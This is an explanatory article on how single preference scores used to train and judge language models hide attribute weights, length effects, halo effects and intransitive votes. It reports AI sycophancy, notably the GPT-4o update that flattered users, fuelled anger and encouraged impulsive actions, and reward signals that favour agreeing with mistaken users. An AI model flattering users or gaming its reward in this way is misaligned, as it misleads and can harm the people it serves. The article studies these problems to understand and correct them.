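# What a Single Preference Score Hides: Length, Style, Unequal Weights and Intransitive Judgments

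## What a holistic preference score records

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests in free text. Most of those requests, such as explaining a tax rule, drafting a letter of complaint or summarising an article, have no single correct answer to check a response against, so developers ask people which responses are good. These people, called annotators or labelers, usually give one overall verdict, known as a holistic preference score, without separate marks for accuracy, tone or anything else. Developers use these scores to rank models and to train them to produce responses that score well.

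An attribute is any single describable property of a response, such as its accuracy, length, formatting or tone. An annotator who gives one verdict has to combine the attributes somehow, and an attribute's implicit weight is how much it moves that verdict. Annotators don't state these weights, so researchers have to infer them from the judgments.

### Ratings, votes and fitted scores

The phrase "preference score" covers three different quantities: a rating, a vote and a fitted score.

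A rating is a mark for one response on a fixed scale. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers rate responses from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought mattered. People use rating scales differently, so a 3 from one person can mean something different from a 3 from another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares rating and voting on aesthetic judgments, annotators' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

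A vote names the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Voters don't need to share a rating scale, and in the same aesthetic comparison their rankings were modestly closer to the group consensus, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 against an overlapping 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. However, a vote doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's interface in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly reduce even graded feedback to one chosen and one rejected response.

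A statistical procedure computes a fitted score from many votes and assigns it either to a single response or, on a leaderboard, to a whole model. For example, the Anthropic researchers turned votes between models into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead in Elo means winning about 64% of the time.

Ratings and votes often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared human ratings from 1 to 7 with independently collected votes on the same 500 pairs of responses. The two formats disagreed on nearly 60% of the pairs, including those on which one format gave a tie and the other a winner. They named opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the 41.5% on which both named a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a single annotator's vote matched the majority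 of three others only 62.7% of the time (with half credit when just one side called a tie). But some of it seems to come from the format. In one case, the voters preferred a response for being dense, while the raters marked it down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

### From votes to a reward

The usual route from votes to a fitted score is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

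$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Elo scores measure the same thing in different units, with one point of $r$ equal to about 174 Elo points.

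A reward model is a model that learns to produce $r$ for responses nobody has judged. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Labelers for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

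This formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt, and a different constant under the next, therefore changes none of the predicted votes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about reward-model training. The InstructGPT team dealt with it in practice by shifting their reward model so that responses written by labelers averaged zero. So a reward of 3 on a cooking question and 1 on a legal question doesn't mean that the cooking answer is better, or that either answer is good.

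For training, the free constant does no harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

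Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the first differs from the second, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt shifts every option equally, so the best $\pi$ stays the same.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the constant to use. The objective above has a known exact solution, and solving that for the reward gives

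$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from another. The resulting loss trains the language model directly on votes, with no separate reward model. The reward is still implicit in the ratio of the two probabilities.

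Best-of-N selection is simpler and doesn't change the language model. The model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues tried this with N = 64 on a small model, Alpaca-7B. A randomly chosen response beat those of a reference model in 33.9% of human votes. Selection with a reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and with one trained on votes to 45.1%. When people rated the same systems' outputs instead of voting on them, the vote-trained reward model's lead disappeared. The choice between ratings and votes therefore affected both what the reward model learned and how people judged the selected responses.

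Training on preferences is now one stage among several. The textbook describes leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds of training, and much of the recent growth has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference data still greatly improves how a model comes across in conversation. In Tülu 3, a model with a fully open training recipe, training on about a million preference pairs substantially raised results on chat leaderboards.

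### Language models as judges

Human verdicts cost money, so developers often use a language-model judge instead. It receives a prompt, one or two responses and instructions, and returns a rating or a vote. The instructions for MT-Bench, a widely used chat benchmark, tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, not to let length influence its verdict, and to answer A, B or a tie. They give no weights for the six attributes, so the judge's vote is as holistic as a person's.

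A preference score also depends on whether the judge compares two responses or rates each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs from MT-Bench, noted which response each of four open-weight judges preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. The rewrite overturned the original verdict in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses directly, and in about 9% when they rated each one separately. Separate ratings may be more robust partly because they are coarser. On a different set of prompts, where both responses followed every instruction and so deserved a tie, separate ratings were identical 85% to 93% of the time. That was correct there, but a scale this coarse could also miss real differences. Judges comparing the same responses directly called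 a tie in at most 7.3% of cases.

### What one vote leaves out

Suppose, unrealistically, that somebody has given two responses to the same question marks out of ten for accuracy, thoroughness and presentation. Response P is accurate but thin and badly laid out. Response Q has some errors, but it covers more and reads better. Two judges, Anna and Ben, agree on all six marks but weight the three criteria differently.

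| | Accuracy | Thoroughness | Presentation | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for P | 9 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Marks for Q | 6 | 8 | 8 | | |
| Anna's weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Ben's weights | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 5.85 | 7.4 |

Anna votes for P and Ben votes for Q, though they agree on every fact. If we use the totals as $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, Anna picks P about 60% of the time and Ben picks Q about 82%.

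Now suppose that only Anna's vote is on file: P chosen, Q rejected. Even a researcher who knew all six marks could conclude very little about her weights. If thoroughness and presentation count equally, P comes out ahead for any accuracy weight above about 0.54, so Anna might care about nothing but accuracy or only slightly more about it than about the rest. In practice the researcher doesn't know the marks either, and then the vote is compatible with almost anything. Asking Anna again and again would at best establish the gap of 0.4 between her two totals, and that gap is a sum of products,

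$$r_P - r_Q = 0.6\,(9-6) + 0.2\,(5-8) + 0.2\,(4-8) = 0.4,$$

which many other weights and marks would produce just as well. Two responses that differ only by two points of accuracy, in front of a judge who gives accuracy a weight of 0.2, also end up 0.4 apart. That judge cares a third as much about accuracy as Anna does, and the votes look the same. Nor does the gap show the level. If both responses were two points worse on everything, Anna's totals would be 5.2 and 4.8, and she would vote exactly as before. To recover the weights, a researcher needs votes on many different pairs and separate measurements of the attributes.

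### Why developers ask for it anyway

A single verdict is cheap and quick to collect. Bansal and colleagues describe more detailed kinds of feedback as difficult and expensive to collect, whereas 46,500 votes from GPT-3.5-Turbo cost them 600 dollars. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people also find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give calibrated marks. The question "which is better?" also works for any task. Older evaluations of machine-written text scored several aspects separately, but Hosking and colleagues note that the criteria were often specific to one task, which makes them little help with a model that writes both product descriptions and how-to guides.

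The more principled reason is that a single verdict lets the person decide how much each quality matters. Anthropic's researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, so they largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. But the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work, since nobody expected them to do much fact-checking. How people weigh these qualities also depends on their instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness first when it collected training data, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful but untrue response could win under the first instruction and lose under the second, and in both cases the record would show only which response was preferred.

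### Four things a score can hide

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, only differences in that scalar matter, and it doesn't matter which annotator is voting. The list helps separate four problems that are easy to confuse, because two of them violate these assumptions and two do not.

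A trade-off is the amount of one attribute that a judge gives up for more of another while the verdict stays the same. Anna would give up one point of accuracy only for three points of thoroughness, and Ben would do it for less than one. As long as a judge's weights stay constant, trade-offs are consistent with the model, because the attributes add up to a single score. But that score doesn't show how much of one attribute the judge would give up for another.

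A model that fits perfectly can also contain confounders. A confounder is a factor that affects both the feature under study and the verdict, so the two can correlate without one causing the other. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that reward models gave longer responses higher scores, and they allow that longer responses may contain more information. If so, judges could prefer those responses for the information, and length might have no effect of its own. Judges may instead like length itself. A judge who only counted words would be entirely consistent, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

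Heterogeneity means systematic differences, as distinct from random error, in how annotators weight attributes. Anna and Ben differ in this way, and a score fitted to their pooled votes describes neither of them.

Preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of scalar scores can reproduce such a cycle, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, count intransitivity and heterogeneity as violations of the Bradley–Terry model. The fitting procedure still produces scores, without flagging the violation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the preferences in the data, giving more weight to pairs that judges compared more often. If A, B and C each win 60% of the votes against the next response in the cycle, and every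 pair receives equally many votes, all three get the same score, just as they would if the judges had no preference among them.

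## The trade-offs between qualities that one score hides

Anna and Ben chose between responses P and Q by adding up weighted marks for accuracy, thoroughness and presentation. A judge who works this way gives response $y$ the score

$$r(y) = w_1 a_1(y) + w_2 a_2(y) + \dots + w_K a_K(y),$$

where $a_k(y)$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in the response. The implicit weight $w_k$ is the change in the score when attribute $k$ rises by one unit and all the others stay the same. The trade-off between two attributes is the ratio of their weights: for one more unit of attribute $j$, the judge gives up $w_j/w_k$ units of attribute $k$. For Anna, that meant three points of thoroughness for one of accuracy.

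Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[a_k(y_1) - a_k(y_2)]\Big),$$

which is a logistic regression of votes on differences in attributes. Fitting it to many votes gives estimates of the weights. If Anna, who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6, votes according to this formula, one extra point of accuracy multiplies the odds that she picks a response by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A weight estimated from ratings is in rating points instead, so the two can't be compared directly. A judge who votes more erratically also gets smaller weights across the board, even if the ratios between them stay the same.

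Marketing researchers and economists have long estimated weights like these. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes conjoint analysis, which treats a product as a bundle of attributes and assumes that consumers pick the bundle with the highest total value. A discrete choice experiment infers the value of each attribute from repeated choices, and *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses one to measure how much people value different ethical principles in AI systems. In such experiments the researcher sets the attributes of every option, so price can vary while quality stays fixed. Preference data for language models usually lack this control, because a model writes the whole response at once and the response's attributes vary together.

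### Judges who apply a veto

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Some judges don't accept every such trade. Suppose a third judge, Clara, rejects any response with fewer than 7 points for accuracy and otherwise uses Ben's weights. She votes for P, as Anna does, because Q has only 6 points. Now someone rewrites Q so that it earns full marks for thoroughness and presentation but keeps its errors. Anna's total for Q rises to 7.6, above the 7.2 she gives P, so she switches to Q, while Clara still votes for P because Q's accuracy remains below 7.

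Clara doesn't give accuracy a single weight. An increase from 6 points to 7 can decide her vote, while an increase from 8 to 9 adds only 0.3 to her total. A regression with fixed weights would still estimate one accuracy weight for her, which would depend on how many of the responses she saw were on each side of her threshold.

Developers sometimes ask for a non-compensatory rule, under which strength in one quality can't make up for weakness in another. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published the guidelines given to annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The guidelines rank four priorities: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When priorities conflict, annotators should favour the one ranked higher, and if two responses tie on everything, they should choose the shorter one. Annotators can also declare both responses invalid,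 which works as a veto.

A single score can reproduce the ranking from an ordered rule of this kind. If each of the four priorities gets a whole-number mark from 0 to 10, weights of 1331, 121, 11 and 1 put the responses in exactly the same order as the rule. A judge who weighed all four priorities against each other with these extreme weights would produce the same ranking.

An overall preference can depend heavily on the rule used to combine a response's attributes. In one example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), which analyses how language-model judges and people reach their verdicts, seven people compared two responses. All seven found response A warmer and response B more direct, and six found A more persuasive (the seventh saw no difference). Yet three preferred A overall and four preferred B, so they combined nearly the same judgments differently. Response A also breaks off before the end,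 and some of the four may have rejected it for being incomplete, regardless of its warmth. We can't tell from the votes whether they did.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much weight different types of error carry. They listed ten types that a response to almost any request should avoid: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. They then collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets.

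One group of crowdworkers rated the outputs from 1 to 5. A different group marked each error type as present or absent, so that the first group wouldn't rate with a list of errors in mind. Each output received four judgments from each group. The researchers averaged the ratings, took the most common answer for each error, and used Lasso regression to predict the ratings from the errors. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets weak ones to exactly zero. Each weight is an estimate of how many points an output loses when it contains that error.

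Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered ratings, but by much less. Four of the ten error types had no weight. When the researchers left out each error type in turn, the weights barely changed.

The small weight on factual errors may suggest that raters hardly mind them, but raters certainly do mind harmful content, even though it received no weight. According to Hosking and colleagues, the four error types without a weight were also the rarest, occurring in less than 1% of outputs, and a regression can't reliably estimate the effect of something that hardly varies.

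The penalty makes this worse, and it's possible to work out by how much. In its usual form, Lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i - b + \sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $s_i$ is the rating of output $i$, $b$ is the expected rating of an output without errors, and $e_{ik}$ is 1 if error $k$ is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose an error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, independently of other errors, and really lowers the rating by $w$ points. Lasso then returns

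$$\hat{w} = \max\Big(0,\; w - \frac{\alpha}{p(1-p)}\Big).$$

Hosking and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. Applied to the average error rates in their data, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Error | Share of outputs | Loss in rating needed for any weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.28% | 3.6 points |
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.2 points |

The average rating was about 3.65 and the lowest possible rating is 1, so even a harmful response that everybody rated 1 would have been less than 3 points below the average. This regression could not have given harmful content a weight, whatever the raters thought of it.

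The same calculation makes the result for refusal more credible, because the penalty reduced the weight of refusal more than that of factual errors, and refusal still came first. However, the low weight of factual errors has another possible cause. Crowdworkers agreed well on what counted as a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on what counted as a factual error (0.64), since checking facts takes effort. Noise in a measured attribute pulls its estimated weight towards zero. Raters also can't mark a response down for an error they haven't noticed. The regression therefore can't show whether raters cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them.

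Weights also depend on which responses people compare. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used a different set of preference pairs and found that refusal did little to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose annotators marked refusals only when the request was reasonable. If refusing is sometimes the right response, or if both responses in a pair tend to refuse, refusal will predict votes poorly even when every annotator has firm views about it.

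In other datasets, two attributes are so closely correlated that no regression could separate them. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output that researchers had constructed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time, and those votes are equally good evidence that they value quality and that they value length.

### The halo effect

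People's overall impression can influence their marks even when they are asked to mark each attribute separately. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this in 1920, and it is now called the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a common definition from 1977: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

Hosking and colleagues came across it through their attention checks. They planted "distractors", outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a request to summarize one article might be paired with a summary of another. Annotators rated the distractor below the other output in the pair over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

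Distractors did badly on relevance and on consistency with the request, as they should. Annotators also marked them as worse than the model's other outputs on factuality and contradiction, although whether a text is true or contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request. Under the instructions, correct information that didn't answer the prompt should still have passed on both, so distractors should have had the same average error rates as the other outputs on these two attributes. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting were no worse, which suggests that the halo effect influences some attributes more easily than others. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

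This evidence is useful because the correct difference is known to be zero. That is unusual, because good responses tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between the marks that a judge gave for separate traits, but attributes most of this to real differences between the essays. After a statistical model had accounted for those differences, the average correlation was 0.26. That figure depends heavily on the method. The same human raters showed a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted to human marks only, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to human and machine marks together. A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs.

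Asking raters about an attribute first also gives it more weight in their overall rating. The crowdworkers who marked errors for Hosking and colleagues gave an overall rating at the end, and in almost every case those ratings correlated more strongly with the errors than did ratings from people who had never seen the list of errors.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the style of the responses to see whether this affected the errors people found. They added one of four hidden instructions to the prompt: sound authoritative and persuasive, sound cautious and uncertain, use technical language, or use words suited to a child. A baseline had no added instruction. Five models, now including Llama 2 13B Chat, wrote 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness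 and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

After excluding refusals, they found these rates of factual errors:

| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

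Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they were the least accurate. Similarly, crowdworkers found 2.6% of assertive responses inconsistent with the request, while the researchers found 19.3% inconsistent. Language complexity did not significantly affect how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

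If the researchers' 300 examples were spread evenly, each instruction had about 60, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The comparison between the cautious and assertive responses is more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses that modest mistakes in those labels wouldn't change the conclusion.

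Assertiveness is a confounder when a researcher uses crowdworkers' error marks to explain ratings, because a confident tone reduces the number of errors people report and may also raise the rating directly. The weight of factual errors in the first experiment could therefore partly reflect the effect of tone.

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness and 0.53 with rated complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that these correlations don't establish causation, since people might also hear confidence in a response because it's good. Assertiveness and complexity are also hard to separate, because people rated simply worded responses as less assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness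 faster than quality, but the evidence is weak because the models also differed in other aspects of their training. The models are from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but confident claims from other models can be hard to check too.

### Weights estimated from votes

Votes can reveal weights on attributes that nobody would list as a criterion, such as whether a response agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to predict votes from features of each pair of responses, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised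 a response's chance of winning, so when the user is wrong, one feature favors agreeing with the user and the other favors the truth.

But agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They graded responses from three datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons; Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

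| Difference in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, so a good part of the overall preference may be for responses that rightly confirm what the user said. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the preference was strongest when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that people reward flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to favour agreement and apply that preference to invalid claims.

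These differences aren't weights in the sense defined above, because they don't hold other attributes constant. A response that agrees with the user might also be clearer or more complete. Controlling for more attributes is difficult too, because when their associations with winning overlap, the estimate for one depends on which others are in the model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found many such overlaps when it included formatting, length and language together in a ranking model of votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where people compare chatbots. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors.

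### The reasons annotators give

Instead of inferring weights, a developer can ask annotators to explain their choices. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated both responses in a pair on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then picked a winner and justified the choice in writing. A language model then identified which of 24 factors, taken from the work of Sharma and colleagues, each justification mentioned.

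Annotators mentioned factors close to the five rated attributes, which Wang and colleagues associate with substance, in 90.1% of their justifications. Only 5.9% of justifications mentioned style, such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive, and 1.4% mentioned something sycophantic, such as agreeing with the user's views. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance.

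The groups are less distinct than their names imply. The substance group includes being informative (63.7% of justifications) and truthful (16.0%), but also being well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%) and well structured (13.5%). One of the example justifications in the guidelines gives both "style and formatting" and additional facts as reasons for preferring a response. An annotator who liked a response for its neat layout could easily be counted in the 90.1%.

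The figures for style and sycophancy may be low because the guidance removed these influences, or because annotators do not report what sways them.

The guidance was more demanding than asking people which response they liked. Annotators were told to search the internet when unsure about facts, to penalise needless length, and to prefer a response that pushes back on a false premise. Community Alignment also shows that people don't necessarily reward agreement when they vote, since agreement had a near-zero effect on votes there. However, that dataset differs from the other two in its annotators and prompts as well as its instructions.

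But the guidance also gave annotators a list of acceptable reasons, and they had just rated five attributes when they wrote their justifications. They could use those terms to explain a preference whatever had actually caused it, even without meaning to mislead. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive text believed it was accurate, so they would have written "more accurate" as their reason.

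The best evidence on self-reports comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how important various attributes were to them, rated responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100, and then explained why they preferred their favourite. They compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them, and found that ratings varied with two features the survey didn't cover. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers with a rating 2.14 points lower.

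People's reasons for preferring a response were more strongly associated with how they perceived it than with its measured text features. When people rated their favourite higher on an attribute, they also tended to give that attribute as a stronger reason, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between reasons and the text feature meant to represent the attribute was only 0.03. Raters also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so a person could choose a longer response, find it more informative, and truthfully give that as the reason.

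Still, people seem to have some insight into what moves them. Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others. Those who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other people saw as strong on it. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from measurement, because counting numbers and capitalised words is a poor way to capture what people mean by "factual". People seem to report their perceptions fairly well, but not the features behind them.

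PRISM's results make the 5.9% and 1.4% poor evidence that NVIDIA's guidance worked. Those figures count how often people mentioned a factor, and a factor can affect people's votes even if they rarely mention it. PRISM doesn't show that the guidance failed, though, since its participants rated freely and its models dated from late 2023. To test the guidance, researchers would have to collect votes on the same pairs with and without it, and estimate the weights from those votes.

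### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

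OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI thinks that users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

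A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

and suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user lowers the main reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5. Once $\lambda$ is above 0.6, agreement pays. The developer chooses $\lambda$ openly, but the 0.5 is an implicit weight, buried in millions of clicks, and nobody chose it.

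OpenAI's checks before release had a similar gap. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model, and the company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users seemed to like the model. If agreeable responses earn more thumbs-up, a test that counts them will favour the model that agrees more. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

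It is unknown how much of the change came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a related test across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The weak pull they found in preference datasets doesn't rule out the thumbs data as a cause, because those datasets record choices between responses, whereas a thumbs-up is a user's reaction to a single response in their own conversation.

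## When length is a confounder and when it is part of quality

Participants in PRISM rated longer responses higher, and there are several possible reasons. Developers often correct preference scores for length, but whether this improves or worsens a score depends on why people preferred the longer responses.

### Why longer responses might win

In a causal graph, an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second. A simple graph for preference votes contains five factors: the user's request, the model, the content of the response, its length, and the verdict. The request and the model each have arrows to content and to length. Content has an arrow to the verdict and one to length, because saying more takes more words. The request also has an arrow to the verdict, because it determines what counts as a good answer. The arrow from length to the verdict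 is disputed.

Suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine, and a judge prefers the longer of two responses. The judge may prefer it because it mentions the deadline, in which case the extra length is a by-product of useful content. The judge doesn't value the length itself, but deleting the extra words would delete the deadline too.

Length may instead be a mediator, a factor through which a cause affects the verdict. If the judge takes a long response as a sign of thoroughness, including the deadline helps both by adding information and by making the response longer. The same number of words of padding would give the same benefit from length.

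Or perhaps the longer response came from a stronger model that both gets the law right and tends to write more. Length then predicts the winner only because length and winning have a common cause, and an editor could trim the response without losing anything the judge values.

The user may also ask for a certain length, such as a detailed letter or a single sentence. The request then affects both how long the responses are and how long the judge wants them to be. Who the user is can also affect both the responses and the preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and are more likely to prefer such answers.

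Whether length is a confounder depends on what the researcher wants to know. In a study of whether length sways judges, the confounders are content, the model and the request. In a study of whether bold text sways judges, length may be a confounder, since a longer response is more likely to need formatting. When the aim is to find the better of two models, length is a mediator, because the choice of model affects response length. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as an undesirable mediator but also call it a confounder.

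### Total and direct effects

Let $V(m,\ell)$ be the judge's score for a response that model $m$ writes at length $\ell$, and let $L(m)$ be the length the model chooses when left alone. The total effect of replacing model $m_0$ with model $m_1$ is the average change in score when each writes at its own length:

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(m_1, L(m_1)) - V(m_0, L(m_0))\big].$$

The direct effect, or more precisely the controlled direct effect, is the average change when both write at the same length:

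$$\text{direct effect at } \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[V(m_1,\ell) - V(m_0,\ell)\big].$$

The total effect shows which model the judge would prefer in ordinary use, while the direct effect shows which it would prefer if length couldn't make a difference. Dubois and colleagues are asking about the direct effect when they ask how a model would do if its outputs were as long as the baseline's. The direct effect can depend on the length at which the models are compared, since one may be better at 50 words and the other at 500.

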